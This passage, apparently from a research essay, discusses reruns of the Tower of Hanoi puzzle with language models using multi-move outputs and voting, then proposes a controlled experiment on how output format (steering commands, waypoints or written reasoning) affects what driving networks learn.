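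Pushkin and Abbé then asked for the next eight moves instead of one whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from different positions. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour in 76% of runs, after always failing at that size when it produced one move at a time. GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models did better with the same weights when they output more than the next move, but the longer output also gave them more chances to correct mistakes.

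The collapse in the Tower of Hanoi therefore looks mostly like a failure to carry out a long computation reliably. Whether it counts as a missing capability depends on how much help is allowed under the most favourable conditions. A model that needs software to store its position and count votes can make every move, but it can't complete the puzzle alone. All these reruns used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may not fail at the same puzzle sizes.

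### An experiment for driving

The driving studies described earlier changed several things along with the output. The networks that Jeon and colleagues compared, for example, received different amounts of history. A fairer experiment would make several copies of one *trunk*, the part of a network that processes the input, and train them on the same recorded drives with the same two seconds of history. The copies would differ in their output:

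- steering and acceleration for the next tenth of a second;
- waypoints for the next four seconds;
- a sentence, such as "the van is pulling out, so slow down", followed by steering and acceleration for the next tenth of a second.

Waypoints also give the trunk more to learn from than a single command does, much as move values did in searchless chess. Researchers should therefore train another copy to output forty commands in a row, which cover the same four seconds. To test whether the sentence helps only by providing extra positions, they could train one more copy with filler tokens in its place. Each version would need several training runs, since PlanT 2.0's scores varied widely between runs.

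After training, the researchers would freeze every trunk and train the same small command layer on its hidden states. All the cars could then drive with the same kind of output and no waypoint controller. If the trunk trained on waypoints still drove better, it would have learned something useful that a command output can express. If its advantage disappeared, that advantage would more likely have come from the waypoints or their controller.

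The researchers would use probes to test how well each trunk predicts where other vehicles will be one to four seconds later. For a control task, they could shuffle these future positions among vehicles with nearly the same current position and speed. A probe that only extrapolates from position and speed would do equally well on the shuffled labels.

The researchers would then change a trunk's prediction of another vehicle so that the vehicle seems about to cross the car's path. They would measure the command or waypoints that the network emits, then let the car keep driving in a simulator to see whether it avoids the predicted vehicle. They would use random changes of the same size as a baseline.

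Some of the driving tests should use pairs of scenes in which the best immediate action is the same but the best plan differs, such as a parked van with its indicator on or off. Others should increase the serial depth. In a chain with one link, a lorry stops in front of the car. In a longer chain, the lorry's stop makes a taxi swerve, which makes a cyclist brake in front of the car.

If training on single commands limits what a network learns, probes of its trunk should do worse at three and four seconds, and training on forty commands should close much of the gap. If written reasoning provides useful serial depth, the network that writes sentences should gain a larger lead as the chains get longer, and lose that lead when the researchers stop it from writing before it acts. If all the trunks predict traffic equally well and respond alike to the interventions, outputting only a steering angle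 and an acceleration would not have limited the computation these tests measure, even if the cars drove differently with their original outputs.
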